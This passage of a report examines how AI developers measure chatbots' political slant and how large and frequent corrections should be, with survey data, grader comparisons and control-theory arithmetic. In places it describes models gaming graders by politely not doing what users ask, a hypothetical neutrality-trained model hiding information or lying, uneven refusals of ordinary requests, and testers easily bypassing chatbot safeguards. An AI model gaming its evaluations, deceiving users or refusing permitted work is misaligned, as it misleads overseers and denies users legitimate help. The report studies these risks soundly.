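OpenAI hasn't announced a political correction as abrupt as Grok's, but researchers have compared several versions of ChatGPT. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) gave the two models the Political Compass Test 100 times each, and both came out as left-wing and libertarian. When the researchers assigned each model a political role, however, only GPT-4 matched the roles in all four of the test's quadrants. An instruction that barely affected GPT-3.5 could therefore have moved GPT-4 a long way, even though their default answers were in the same quadrant.

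In *"Turning right"?*, Liu, Panwang and Gu (2025) did find a rightward shift when they gave the same test to earlier and later releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All the releases were left-wing and libertarian, but the later ones scored significantly further right. This looks like a slow approach to the centre. Cautious corrections after complaints could have caused it, but so could ordinary changes in training, and OpenAI doesn't publish enough about each release to tell which.

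On Phan and colleagues' measure of equal treatment, OpenAI's more recent models got worse and then partly recovered: GPT-5 scored 64.7%, GPT-5.1 52.1%, GPT-5.2 43.0% and GPT-5.5 57.2%. The fall and recovery might have nothing to do with political complaints, since OpenAI changed many other things between these releases.

Comparisons of major releases can also miss brief changes. Metaxa and Engler run AI Watchman, a system that asks chatbots the same questions about hundreds of social topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5 began refusing more questions about abortion. Its refusal rate returned to normal a week later, so a study comparing the model in August and October would have missed the change. Metaxa and Engler think such changes may reflect decisions inside the company but say they can't prove it from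 their data.

Chatbots' political judgments usually seem to change little from day to day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked them daily for 25 days in October 2026 and found little drift, except after a change to one of Mistral's systems. A sudden jump therefore probably means that the developer changed something. However, 25 days is too short to show how a model's judgments would change over several rounds of complaints.

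Some longer records don't answer this question. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) followed models through an election season, when complaints and corrections should be frequent, but left changes in their political lean for future work. Researchers can't fill gaps like this once a company has retired a model. Grok 3 is no longer available, so the comparison with Grok 4.3 was possible only because someone had saved the February conversations.

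### Has anyone tested the whole loop?

It is unclear whether anyone has published an experiment in which, over several rounds, users complain, a developer corrects the model and the same users react to the new version. Studies have covered parts of this process. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people used a chatbot for months, but the researchers didn't adjust it in response to what participants said. Players in Sterman's experiment made repeated corrections that took effect after a delay, but they were managing beer orders in a simulated supply chain.

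*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) trained a series of models on political tweets, with later models learning from text that earlier ones had written. The share of politically neutral tweets grew, so the models moved away from strong partisanship while still writing about politics. This happened without any complaints, so repeated retraining can evidently change a model's political output by itself. An experiment on complaints would therefore need a comparison model retrained the same number of times without them.

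A large AI company could run such an experiment more easily than a university could. It could randomly divide users into groups, start every group with the same model, and correct each group's version using only that group's complaints. If it used a small gain for some groups and a large one for others, it could see which versions settled and which oscillated.

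## Which measurement of political slant could steady the process?

A developer can use complaints to find the point where the two sides' objections balance, but that point may be some way from its target. To know when to stop correcting, the developer needs a measure of slant that doesn't depend on who complains. It also has to decide what a score of zero means, and people who agree that chatbots should be neutral can still disagree about that.

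### Four meanings of zero

When the Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro both argued against the death penalty. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* notes that most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, according to Gallup. Whether those two answers were biased depends on which position the measurement treats as neutral.

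If zero is the median user's view, and users resemble the American public, both answers were too far left. A developer could find this zero with an ordinary opinion poll. But it would differ between a chatbot popular with students and one popular with pensioners, and it would move whenever opinion changed or users left. A chatbot at this zero would also take the majority's side on every question.

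Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes "maximum equal approval" instead. Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, would show an answer to people on each side of a debate and ask whether it fairly includes their view. Among answers that all sides approve at the same rate, the best is the one with the highest rate. An answer that 65% of each side approved would beat one that 80% of supporters and 50% of opponents approved, as well as one that only 40% of each side approved. A one-sided argument against the death penalty would fail because supporters of the death penalty wouldn't find their view in it.

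A tester using paired prompts might ask a model for one essay in favour of abolishing the death penalty and another in favour of keeping it. The model scores zero for slant if it writes both equally well. GPT-5.5 could score zero and still argue for abolition whenever someone asked it an open question about the death penalty.

Accuracy on factual questions is a narrower standard. A chatbot should be right about what executions cost and how many death row prisoners have been cleared by courts, whichever side the facts help. But it could argue against the death penalty using only true statements. Stray notes that people can deceive with facts alone, so accuracy works better as a separate requirement than as a definition of neutrality. The federal purchasing rules also treat truth and neutrality separately.

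Stray also rejects a definition under which a neutral chatbot never changes anyone's mind. A developer could train for this by measuring how conversations affected voting intentions and penalising any shift. The resulting model would try to stop people from changing their minds, even when they had good reasons to, and might hide information or lie to do so.

Equal approval seems the best of these definitions for contested questions of value, but it shares part of the problem with complaints, because the side that is harder to please has more influence. Take the earlier scale, on which left-wing users want −1 and right-wing users want +1. Suppose 90% of left-wing users and 70% of right-wing users approve of an answer exactly where they want it, and approval falls by 30 percentage points for each point of distance. The two sides then approve equally at +0.33, where half of each is satisfied.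 If the two percentages were swapped, they would approve equally at −0.33. A side could therefore pull the model towards itself by withholding approval, though a random sample would at least prevent it from gaining influence by sending in more responses.

### If perfect neutrality is impossible

There is a good argument that no answer can be fully neutral. Anyone writing about the death penalty has to choose which facts to put first, which words to use and whose objections to answer, and each choice helps somebody. Refusing to answer is also a choice, as when the America.gov chatbot stopped discussing the 2020 election. The groups that jointly opposed the FTC's proposal made the related point that a language model has no unaltered version to return to.

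OpenAI may have run into this limit in its own testing. It wrote reference answers to illustrate its standard of objectivity, and even those fell short of a perfect score from its grader. The grader might have been too strict, but a developer that kept correcting its model until the model scored perfectly would never stop.

One reply is that neutrality can still come in degrees. An answer that most people on both sides consider fair is closer to neutral than an answer only one side accepts, and a developer can work towards the better answer without having a perfect one.

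For stability, keeping the zero fixed matters more than getting it exactly right. If the developer's zero is really two points to the right, its model will settle two points to the right, but it won't swing any more than it would have with the correct zero. If the developer instead defines zero as the median user's view in one round and as equal approval in the next, it will make corrections even when neither the model nor the users have changed.

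A harder objection to answer is that somebody must decide which views belong in an answer. The Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, and Google's Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour. Its answer would score well on a test that rewards giving both sides. The Decoder objects that some positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. A developer can handle the scientific cases by checking facts separately, but no survey can settle which moral positions a model should present as reasonable.

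Companies currently decide how to measure political slant in their models. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, wrote in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the Trump administration had demanded unbiased AI but had not yet explained how to define or measure bias, which in effect left the choice to technology executives.

OpenAI's definition describes how a model should behave, without specifying a position on a scale. OpenAI says in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT should be "objective by default, with the user in control", and shouldn't conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge people in a particular direction. Nine days after updating that page in October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and human agency. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and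 new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the "red-line" principles had not changed.

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. OpenAI would break this promise if it responded to complaints with a hidden instruction to favour one party, but presumably not if it added an instruction to be balanced. The promise concerns intentions, so OpenAI could keep it even if ChatGPT accidentally leaned far to one side. It therefore limits how engineers may correct the model but gives them no way to tell when they have finished.

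### Asking people from both parties

Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer measured slant by asking Americans to judge chatbots' answers. The researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. They also asked participants what else they would ask a chatbot and added some of those prompts to the study.

Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, or about 18 per person and 250 for every combination of model and topic. Participants compared answers head to head and assessed their partisan slant without knowing which model had written them, so they couldn't judge an answer by the company's reputation or its owner's politics.

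Comparisons can also show a developer roughly what lean people want, which complaints seldom do. Someone who sees two answers can pick the fairer one, and the developer may know where each answer lies on the political spectrum. The comparison alone shows only which answer is further left or right, so the survey must also ask people whether an answer is slanted at all.

Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. The agreement between parties is better evidence of a real lean than complaints from either party would be, because the hostile media effect should have led Democrats to see a bias towards Republicans in the same answers. The researchers also argue that participants weren't simply mistaking facts for slant, because most of the questions involved trade-offs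 between values that facts can't settle.

The two parties could still share a mistaken idea of where the middle is. They might also agree on the direction of the lean but not its size, so a developer should look at each party's ratings separately before deciding how far to adjust the model.

The researchers then added an instruction telling the models to be neutral. The models expressed more ambivalence, and people saw less of a left-wing lean in their answers. The effect was strongest among Republicans, and users reported greater satisfaction. The change in perceived slant may be the study's most useful result for a developer, because it shows that ordinary people can notice a correction in a model's answers. But Phan and colleagues found that Anthropic's even-handedness instructions made Claude less helpful. A survey about slant could miss that drop in helpfulness unless it included a question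 about whether the answers were useful.

The lab published these results in May 2025, and developers have since replaced most of those models. Surveying another 10,000 people for every change to a system prompt would be slow and expensive, so developers have started using AI graders.

### OpenAI's score has no direction

OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Staff wrote five questions for each topic, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. The neutral question about the border asks what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative question describes the country as being invaded and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

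GPT-5 thinking, a version of OpenAI's model that reasons before it answers, checks each answer for the five faults listed in this report's first section and scores it from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The worst scores for two older models, GPT-4o and o3, were 0.107 and 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

Like Meta's figures for Llama 4, the score doesn't separate left from right. A developer whose correction moved a model's slant from −4 to +4 might therefore conclude that the correction had done nothing and push again in the same direction. An easy fix is to have the grader record which side each one-sided answer favoured.

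OpenAI reported that charged liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. This difference shows how models respond to angry users, which isn't the same as their usual lean. A developer that treated it as a general left-wing lean might move every answer to the right, including answers to neutral questions that were already balanced.

The test also leaves out answers that rely on web search. OpenAI started with American English, although it says early results show similar kinds of bias in other regions.

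### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's test measures whether Claude handles paired prompts even-handedly. The company reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had scored 99%. For *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot checked five Anthropic pages but did not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that run.

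The site also ran its own test of 36 pairs, with two graders from outside Anthropic. They judged Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 35 or 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34 or 35. These results are consistent with a high score but can't confirm 99%, because the test had a different design and, with so few pairs, the margin of error runs from 82% to 100%.

Repeating a request can matter as much as adding new ones. In the site's test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined a request for an email to a neighbour in seven of ten tries for the Republican version and one of ten for the Democratic version. At those rates, someone who tried each version once would see both treated the same way about a third of the time.

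A score of 99% also leaves hardly any room to show improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model is slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. Once models score this high, the developer needs harder pairs to tell whether a correction has helped.

The choice of grader can change the result too. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already graded. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes called a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. If a developer rewarded a model for high scores from such a grader, the model could learn to acknowledge political requests politely without carrying them out.

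### The Washington Post's count

The Post sorted answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The figures below come from The Decoder and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. The last column is the right-only share minus the left-only share, so a negative number means the model leaned left.

| Model | Left only | Right only | Both | Difference |
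|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% | −77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | −63 |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% | −47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% | −43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% | −7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% | −7 |

Gab, a right-wing social media platform, advertises its AI model Arya as conservative, yet Arya's answers leaned left far more often than right. A company's stated politics are evidently a poor substitute for measuring its model's answers.

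Grok and Gemini have the same difference, but Gemini almost always gave both sides, while Grok took one side in nearly three-quarters of its answers, split fairly evenly between left and right. A developer that corrected Grok until the difference reached zero could leave all of those answers one-sided. For example, Grok gave only the right-leaning case on trans rights, and Musk has publicly taken the same position.

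All of these percentages are consistent with a list of 30 questions. If the list was that long, GPT-5.5 gave 24 left-only answers, and moving two questions to another column would change a model's result by about seven points. If we treat the 30 questions as a random sample of everything people might ask about politics, GPT-5.5's true share of left-only answers could be anywhere from about 63% to 91%. Thirty questions are easily enough to show a lean to the left, but too few to tell whether a modest correction has worked.

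### Why the results disagree

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias, while the Post found one-sided answers from GPT-5.5 more than 80% of the time. They tested different models, but much of the gap is probably because OpenAI's figure is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code, while the Post's is a share of answers to contested political questions.

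Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude are about politics. If the same share of ChatGPT's responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of political ones. That is still tiny, so the two tests must also differ in their questions or in what they count as bias.

The share of all responses that are politically biased can also change when the model doesn't. By Election Day, about 10% of American Claude conversations touched on politics, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Even if the rate of bias in political answers had stayed the same, the increase in political conversations would have raised the overall rate by nearly three-quarters. A developer watching only the overall rate might think its latest update had made the model more partisan and correct a fault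 that had not changed.

Tests also differ in whether they use direct questions or writing tasks. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study that gave six models 77 kinds of writing task, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 issues. It produced just over 148,000 texts, about three for every combination of model, task and issue. GPT stood out for writing mostly neutral and balanced texts, whereas in the Post's test it was the most one-sided of the six models. GPT might really be more balanced when it writes an analysis than when it answers a direct question, in which case a single figure for its lean would hide the difference.

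Chalmers researchers also used a different zero point. They compared the models' texts with the positions of Swedish parties in the 2026 election and found that most models were near the middle. GPT-5.5's support for a single-payer healthcare system counted as left-leaning in the Post's test, but supporting publicly funded healthcare is ordinary in Sweden. A developer with users in both countries can't make one answer neutral on both scales, so it would need separate targets or an answer that explains the disagreement.

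Two tests can disagree even about the direction of a model's slant, as they did with Grok. It leaned slightly left overall in the Post's test. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about news and politics. Grok's biased answers mainly favoured the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Forum AI's questions covered current affairs, where a model's choice of sources matters more. The study found that 90% of answers about elections failed, but that figure combines errors of accuracy, bias and sourcing. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, which a developer shouldn't try to correct by moving the model left or right.

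AI graders may also have a political lean. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked models to classify news articles and found that they frequently labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. Similarly, graders in *PoliticsBench* placed a deliberately balanced answer to the left of zero. If a developer corrected its chatbot until such a grader called it neutral, the chatbot would end up to the right of neutral. Sakhawat and colleagues also found that the models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content, so a grader might not detect a correction that had gone much too far to the right. They tested news articles rather than chatbot answers, but their results are a good reason to test a grader on answers that people have already judged.

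### What makes a measurement useful for corrections

A developer needs a measurement that covers what people really ask, gives the direction of the lean and separates one topic from another. Even if the developer averages several readings before acting, the random variation has to be smaller than the corrections it wants to check. The measurement also has to be quick, preferably enough to use before release. Complaints arrive only after people have used a new version, but a developer can run an automated test on that version the same day and find out how far its correction moved the model.

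The last requirement is that a good score should still indicate a fair model after the developer has tried to improve the score. OpenAI says it built its evaluation both to test and to train its models. Training this way is sensible, but a model may learn what the grader rewards without becoming fairer in other conversations. Publishing the questions creates a similar risk. The Post put its code online so that others could check its work, but a developer could also use it to prepare a model for the next test.

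| Measurement | Covers real use? | Shows direction? | Random variation | Speed | Topic detail | Hard to train against? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization Research Lab's survey | Fairly well, for Americans | Yes | Low for a whole model, higher for one topic | Slow | 30 topics | Yes, if the developer doesn't train on the ratings |
| OpenAI's grader | Fairly well, without web search | No | Probably low, but depends on the grader | Fast | 100 topics | No, since OpenAI also uses it for training |
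| Anthropic's paired prompts | Only requests that have a natural opposite | Only if testers record which side got the better answer | Low with many pairs and repeated tries | Fast | Good if results are split by topic | Only with new pairs and more than one grader |
| The Post's count, from The Decoder | Direct questions only | Yes | High | Fairly fast | About one question per topic | Only with new questions |

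Other methods are faster but give a developer less information. Maxim Lott's website Tracking AI runs the Political Compass Test on chatbots every day. Daily readings could reveal a sudden change within hours of an update. But the questions are public, and few people ask a chatbot to agree or disagree with a list of statements. Some models refuse to take political quizzes. Brookings found that testers could easily get around most chatbots' safeguards, but the answers they get that way may differ from what ordinary users see.

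*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) uses item response theory, a statistical method common in educational testing, to measure bias without relying on people's judgments. The method accounts for how much each question reveals, much as a hard exam question separates the strongest students from the rest. A test could therefore need fewer questions, but the developer would still have to decide which score counts as neutral.

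### A combination that could work

The best option is probably to survey people to define neutral and use an automated test to track the model between surveys. The developer would show recent answers, without the model's name, to a random sample of the public that includes enough people from each side. Respondents would say which way each answer leaned and, following Stray, whether it fairly included their own view. A sample of the public is better than a sample of users because it doesn't change when dissatisfied users leave.

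The developer would then score the same answers with an AI grader that records the direction of slant. Suppose the public rates the model's answers on immigration at −3 and the grader rates them at −5. The grader's score is two points too far left, so the developer should stop correcting when that score reaches −2. Without the survey, the developer would aim for a grader score of 0 and end up with a model at +2.

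That adjustment applies only to the grader the developer tested. If the developer switches to a newer grader model, it should use that model to rescore some old answers, or it could mistake a change in the grader for a change in the chatbot. The developer would also need a separate adjustment for each topic if the grader judged abortion differently from tax.

Paired prompts would catch a model that gave balanced answers to open questions but wrote better speeches for one party than the other. Consistency training could then address that fault directly, though someone should check factual claims first. Outsiders could hold back some of the questions and change them regularly, which would make it harder to train a model to pass.

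Complaints would still be useful for finding faults nobody had thought to test. A burst of complaints about answers on farming subsidies could lead the developer to add that subject to the next survey. The survey would show whether the answers leaned and in which direction, so the number of complaints wouldn't set the size of the correction.

Most of the evidence for this combination comes from studies of its separate parts. The neutrality-prompt experiment shows that ordinary people can detect a correction. Encouragingly, the 2025 survey and the Post's test a year later both found Gemini the most balanced and OpenAI's models the most slanted, although they tested different models and judged slant differently. But Chalmers' contrary result for GPT shows that this ranking may not hold for other tasks or countries.

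A grader that matches people's judgments at the start may stop matching them after a developer has used it for several rounds of correction. This is the most important thing to test, and it is unclear whether anyone has. A company could do so by repeating the survey after those rounds. If the grader no longer detected a lean but Democrats and Republicans still agreed on which way the model leaned, the company would know that it had trained the model to score well with the grader.

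## How large and how frequent should corrections be?

A developer with a survey and an automated test still has to decide how much of each reading to act on. If a chatbot scores −3 on the test, part of that score may be due to chance, such as which questions came up or how the model happened to word its answers, and changing the model to offset that part makes it worse.

### Deming's funnel

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming illustrated the problem with a funnel and some marbles. A person aims the funnel at a target and drops marbles through it one at a time. The marbles come to rest scattered around the target even though the aim is right. Pyzdek's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* quotes Deming's rules for what the person might do after each drop.

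The best rule is to leave the funnel alone. Moving it after every drop to make up for the full last miss is more tempting, but it doubles the variance of the marbles' positions, which is their average squared distance from the mean.

Suppose a marble rolls 2 cm too far right by chance. The person moves the funnel 2 cm left, so it now aims 2 cm left of the target, and the next marble lands with that error plus its own chance deviation. Each position is therefore the difference between two independent chance deviations. If each deviation has variance σ², the difference has variance 2σ².

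Two of Deming's other rules give even worse results. Under one, a person who sees a marble land 10 cm to the right of the target sets the funnel 10 cm to the left of the target, wherever the funnel was before. The marbles then swing from side to side, further and further out. A chatbot can do the same when its developer treats "further right" as a position. Under the other rule, the person aims at the spot where the last marble landed, and the marbles wander away from the target. A developer would be following this rule if it used each released version as the neutral standard for judging the next.

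Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that the lesson holds only in certain situations, and that continuous process industries have had excellent results from active correction for decades. The objection is fair, because Deming's funnel starts on target and nothing disturbs it, whereas a chatbot may start well off target and any new release can shift it. The developer needs to correct real errors without reacting to noise.

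### How much of each reading to act on

Let e again be the model's true error, and let each reading be e + n, where n is random noise with variance σ² and an average of zero. A correction with gain k gives

next e = e − k × (e + n) = (1 − k) × e − k × n

After many rounds, the error's variance, V, stops changing. The noise in each reading is independent of the current error, so the variances add:

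V = (1 − k)² × V + k² × σ²

V = kσ² / (2 − k)

With a gain of 1, V is σ². The model would have stayed at the target if the developer had left it there, but the corrections make it vary as much as the noise in the test. As in Deming's result, the variance of the readings doubles, to 2σ², because each reading includes the model's movement as well as fresh noise. With a gain of 0.2, V is only 0.11σ².

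The drawback is that real errors take longer to correct. In this table, the noise has a standard deviation of three points.

| Gain | Variance that noise adds to the lean | Typical wobble, in points | Rounds to remove 90% of a real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | 3.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33σ² | 1.7 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.11σ² | 1.0 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.05σ² | 0.7 | 22 |

These figures assume that readings describe the current version. With older readings, the gain also has to stay below the limits for delay.

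Chen and Elsayed, in *Design and Performance Analysis of the Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Mean Estimate*, worked out the best gain for a process with noise and occasional real shifts. They added the error from noise, the same kσ²/(2 − k), to the error from correcting shifts late, and found the gain that minimizes the total. If there are no real shifts, the best gain is zero. By their formula, it is about 0.12 if shifts typically as large as the noise happen once in 100 rounds, and 0.23 if they happen once in 20. If the shifts are twice as large as the noise and happen once in 20 rounds, it rises to 0.43.

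Their practical example was the thickness of a layer on silicon wafers at a Taiwanese chip factory. Real shifts happened in about a quarter of production runs and were slightly smaller than the noise, which gave a best gain of 0.225. But these shifts didn't show up in a sample of 30 readings and became clear only in the full set of 175. A developer that tested its chatbot once a month would have only 12 readings after a year, so it would have to choose its gain partly by judgment.

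The developer could also average several readings before acting. *Deming's Funnel Problem* recommends dropping several marbles first, then moving the funnel once by the average miss. The average of nine readings has a variance of σ²/9, so one full correction based on it leaves the same variance as a gain of 0.2.

If those nine readings take nine rounds, a ten-point error persists for all nine and adds up to 90 point-rounds. With a gain of 0.2, the total would be 50 because the error starts shrinking at once. Averaging is much more attractive when the developer can run nine automated tests in a day, each with new questions, and make one correction afterwards.

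Averaging removes only errors that differ between readings. If the grader leans left, all nine readings will share that bias. Changing graders can also change the scoring scale. Anthropic could not perfectly match the confidence thresholds of the Claude and GPT-5 graders it used, because one scored answers from the probabilities of possible next words and the other wrote out its scores.

Answers may also differ between users, which a test from a blank account can't detect. In an audit described in CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 American ChatGPT users asked the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies rated the slant of the answers. Because each user repeated the questions, researchers can separate chance variation from differences between users. A developer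 could use the same design to estimate σ².

### Ignoring small errors

Even with a small gain, the developer changes the model every round, and each change takes testing time and may disturb the model's answers on other subjects. For processes that are expensive to adjust, the standard engineering policy is to leave the process alone while its predicted error stays inside a band around the target, then correct the whole predicted error once it leaves the band. *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy* (Del Castillo and Göb, 2019) traces this policy to George Box and Gwilym Jenkins, who in 1963 compared a chemical process with a machine tool. Each adjustment to the machine tool has a large fixed cost, whatever its size, which makes this policy the cheapest. The more an adjustment costs, the wider the band should be.

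Jensen and Vardeman showed that leaving a band of small errors uncorrected can be worthwhile even when adjustments are free, if those adjustments are imprecise. Suppose a round of fine-tuning typically ends up two points from where the developer aimed. Correcting a one-point error would replace a squared error of 1 with an average squared error of 4. The developer should leave that error alone until its fine-tuning is more precise.

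Del Castillo and Göb also cite work by Crowder showing that the best band widens towards the end of a production run, when little time remains to benefit from an adjustment. By the same reasoning, a developer that plans to replace a model next month should tolerate a larger error in it.

Some developers may be unable to judge the size of an error and simply move the model a fixed distance, h, whenever its lean is outside a tolerance band from −w to +w. They can still avoid a cycle if

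(d + 1) × h ≤ 2w

where d is the delay in rounds. To see why, suppose the model approaches from the left. Its last position outside the band is below −w. One step takes it from there into the band, but the developer is still responding to older versions and makes d more steps in the same direction. The model therefore ends up (d + 1) × h to the right of its last outside position. If that distance is no more than the width of the band, 2w, the model can't come out on the other side.

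With w = 3 and h = 4, a model at −8 goes to −4 and then 0 if there is no delay, and stays there. With a delay of one round, two steps total eight points, which is more than the band's width of six. The model goes to −4, 0, +4, +4, 0, −4, −4, 0 and keeps cycling indefinitely. Some starting points avoid the cycle, such as −10, from which the model stops at +2. Steps of up to three points would avoid it from any starting point. With a delay of two rounds, the limit would be two points.

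The band within which the developer makes no correction has to be wide compared with the noise, or chance readings will trigger corrections. With a band of ±3 points, a model exactly on target will get a reading outside the band about a third of the time if the noise has a standard deviation of three points, but only about once in 370 readings if the standard deviation is one point. However, a wide band also leaves any real error inside it uncorrected.

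A rule that corrects a chatbot only when its average lean leaves a set band would miss errors on different subjects that cancel out. Del Castillo and Göb's method for two related outputs scales the size of each error by its usual variation, adds the two, and triggers an adjustment when the total exceeds a set limit. If both subjects vary equally, a chatbot at −5 on tax and +5 on crime would count as ten points off target.

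### How long to wait between corrections

Waiting between corrections gives users time to react to the current version, so the developer is less likely to correct the same error twice. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compared two schedules for a model that influences its own data: releasing an updated model after every new piece of data, and making many updates privately before each release. Both converge if the model's influence is weak enough. In experiments, frequent release generally did better when people reacted weakly to the model, while waiting did better when they reacted strongly.

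Complaints about a notorious subject probably belong in the second category. Waiting also suits a developer that has plenty of data but finds each release expensive.

The pause between corrections should last until the slowest large group of users has caught up with the last change, following the delayed retraining that Brown and colleagues studied. If some users take six weeks to notice a change, two weeks of complaints are weak evidence of whether the correction worked. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) gives an algorithm that estimates where people's reactions will settle before they do. That would be useful here, but the developer would need a reliable picture of how users' impressions change, and probably doesn't have one.

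Choosing how long to wait between corrections is harder when opinion also changes independently of the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) analyses both release schedules in this setting. Its guarantee for frequent release requires that shifts in the stable point shrink quickly over time. Shifts caused by elections and scandals are unlikely to do so, so a developer should expect to keep measuring indefinitely.

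### Predicting where the corrections will end

A developer that still corrects from complaints can test three successive versions and use Hardt's estimate to see where the process is heading. In Hardt's equation, each new lean equals a constant plus a fixed number, c, times the previous lean. Subtracting one round's equation from the next removes the constant, so each change in the lean is c times the previous change.

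Readings of −10, −1 and +1.7 give changes of 9 and 2.7, so c is 2.7 / 9, or 0.3, and the gain is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. The remaining changes will be about 0.8, 0.2 and so on. They add up to 2.7 × 0.3 / 0.7, or about 1.2, so the lean will settle near +2.9.

For a developer with a target of 0, the estimate is a warning that complaints balance almost three points to the right.

The estimate fails if the users' preferred lean has moved, because the second change then partly reflects that move. The same three readings fit a developer with a gain of 0.9 whose users wanted 0 in the first round and +2 in the second. The first correction takes the model from −10 to −1, and the second takes it nine-tenths of the way from −1 to +2, to +1.7. The model would then settle at +2 rather than +2.9, and the developer would have underestimated the gain.

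Hardt's calculation also assumes that the readings contain no noise. Moving the middle reading one point to the right would change the predicted resting point to about +2.0, and moving it one point to the left would change it to about +4.9. The developer should average several tests of each version before trusting the result, and repeat the calculation with a fourth version if possible.

### A worked run

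The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer has a target of 0 on every topic and a tolerance band of ±3. It tests 100 topics, the same number as OpenAI's evaluation, with a grader that records which way each answer leans and has been checked against a representative survey. Single answers vary with a standard deviation of three points, so the developer averages nine per topic to reduce the standard error to one point.

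Complaints about rent control suddenly increase, with 400 users calling the chatbot too left-wing and 90 calling it too right-wing. Staff read a sample and find that some users are objecting to an incorrect rent figure, which staff fix immediately. They then test the chatbot on rent control. The reading is −8, and a new survey gives a consistent result. Staff make no further use of the complaint totals.

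The developer aims to remove half of the error. The reading is precise enough to justify a larger correction, but staff don't yet know how strongly the model will respond. If they aim for half, the model would have to respond more than twice as strongly as expected to cross the target.

| Week | Version tested | Rent control | Immigration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Current version | −8 | +1 | Aim for −4 on rent control |
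| 1 | First candidate | −2 | +5 | Reject |
| 2 | Second candidate | −4 | +2 | Release, then wait six weeks |
| 8 | Released version | −4 | +2 | Aim for −2 on rent control |
| 9 | Third candidate | −2 | +2 | Release, then wait six weeks |
| 15 | Released version | −2 | +2 | Stop correcting |

The first candidate moves rent control six points instead of four. Staff reject it because it also pushes immigration outside the band. They write fewer, narrower training examples, and the second candidate does what they wanted.

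In the first fortnight after the release, 350 users still say the chatbot is too left-wing on rent control. Staff record which version each complaint concerns and do not change the model. If another developer kept correcting in response to complaints one round old, and its model responded as strongly as the first candidate did, its actual gain would be 0.75 and its model would go from −8 to −2, then +4, then +5.5.

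In week 20 the developer releases a general update, and complaints about rent control rise again, this time from the left. The pre-release test had shown no problem, but it didn't cover answers that use web search. Staff test those answers in both versions and find that the update moved them from −2 to +4.

The developer set its rollback rule in advance. If any topic moves at least four points between versions, staff test both versions again with new questions, and if the second test confirms the move, they restore the old version. The second test matters because, with 100 topics and this much noise, chance alone would produce a four-point difference on at least one topic in more than a third of releases. With both tests, chance alone would cause a rollback in fewer than one release in 400.

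After the rollback, staff exclude complaints about the withdrawn version when they measure the restored one. They keep the topic on their list and add web search to the test. The restored version was still inside the band, so they don't move it further left to make up for the bad update.

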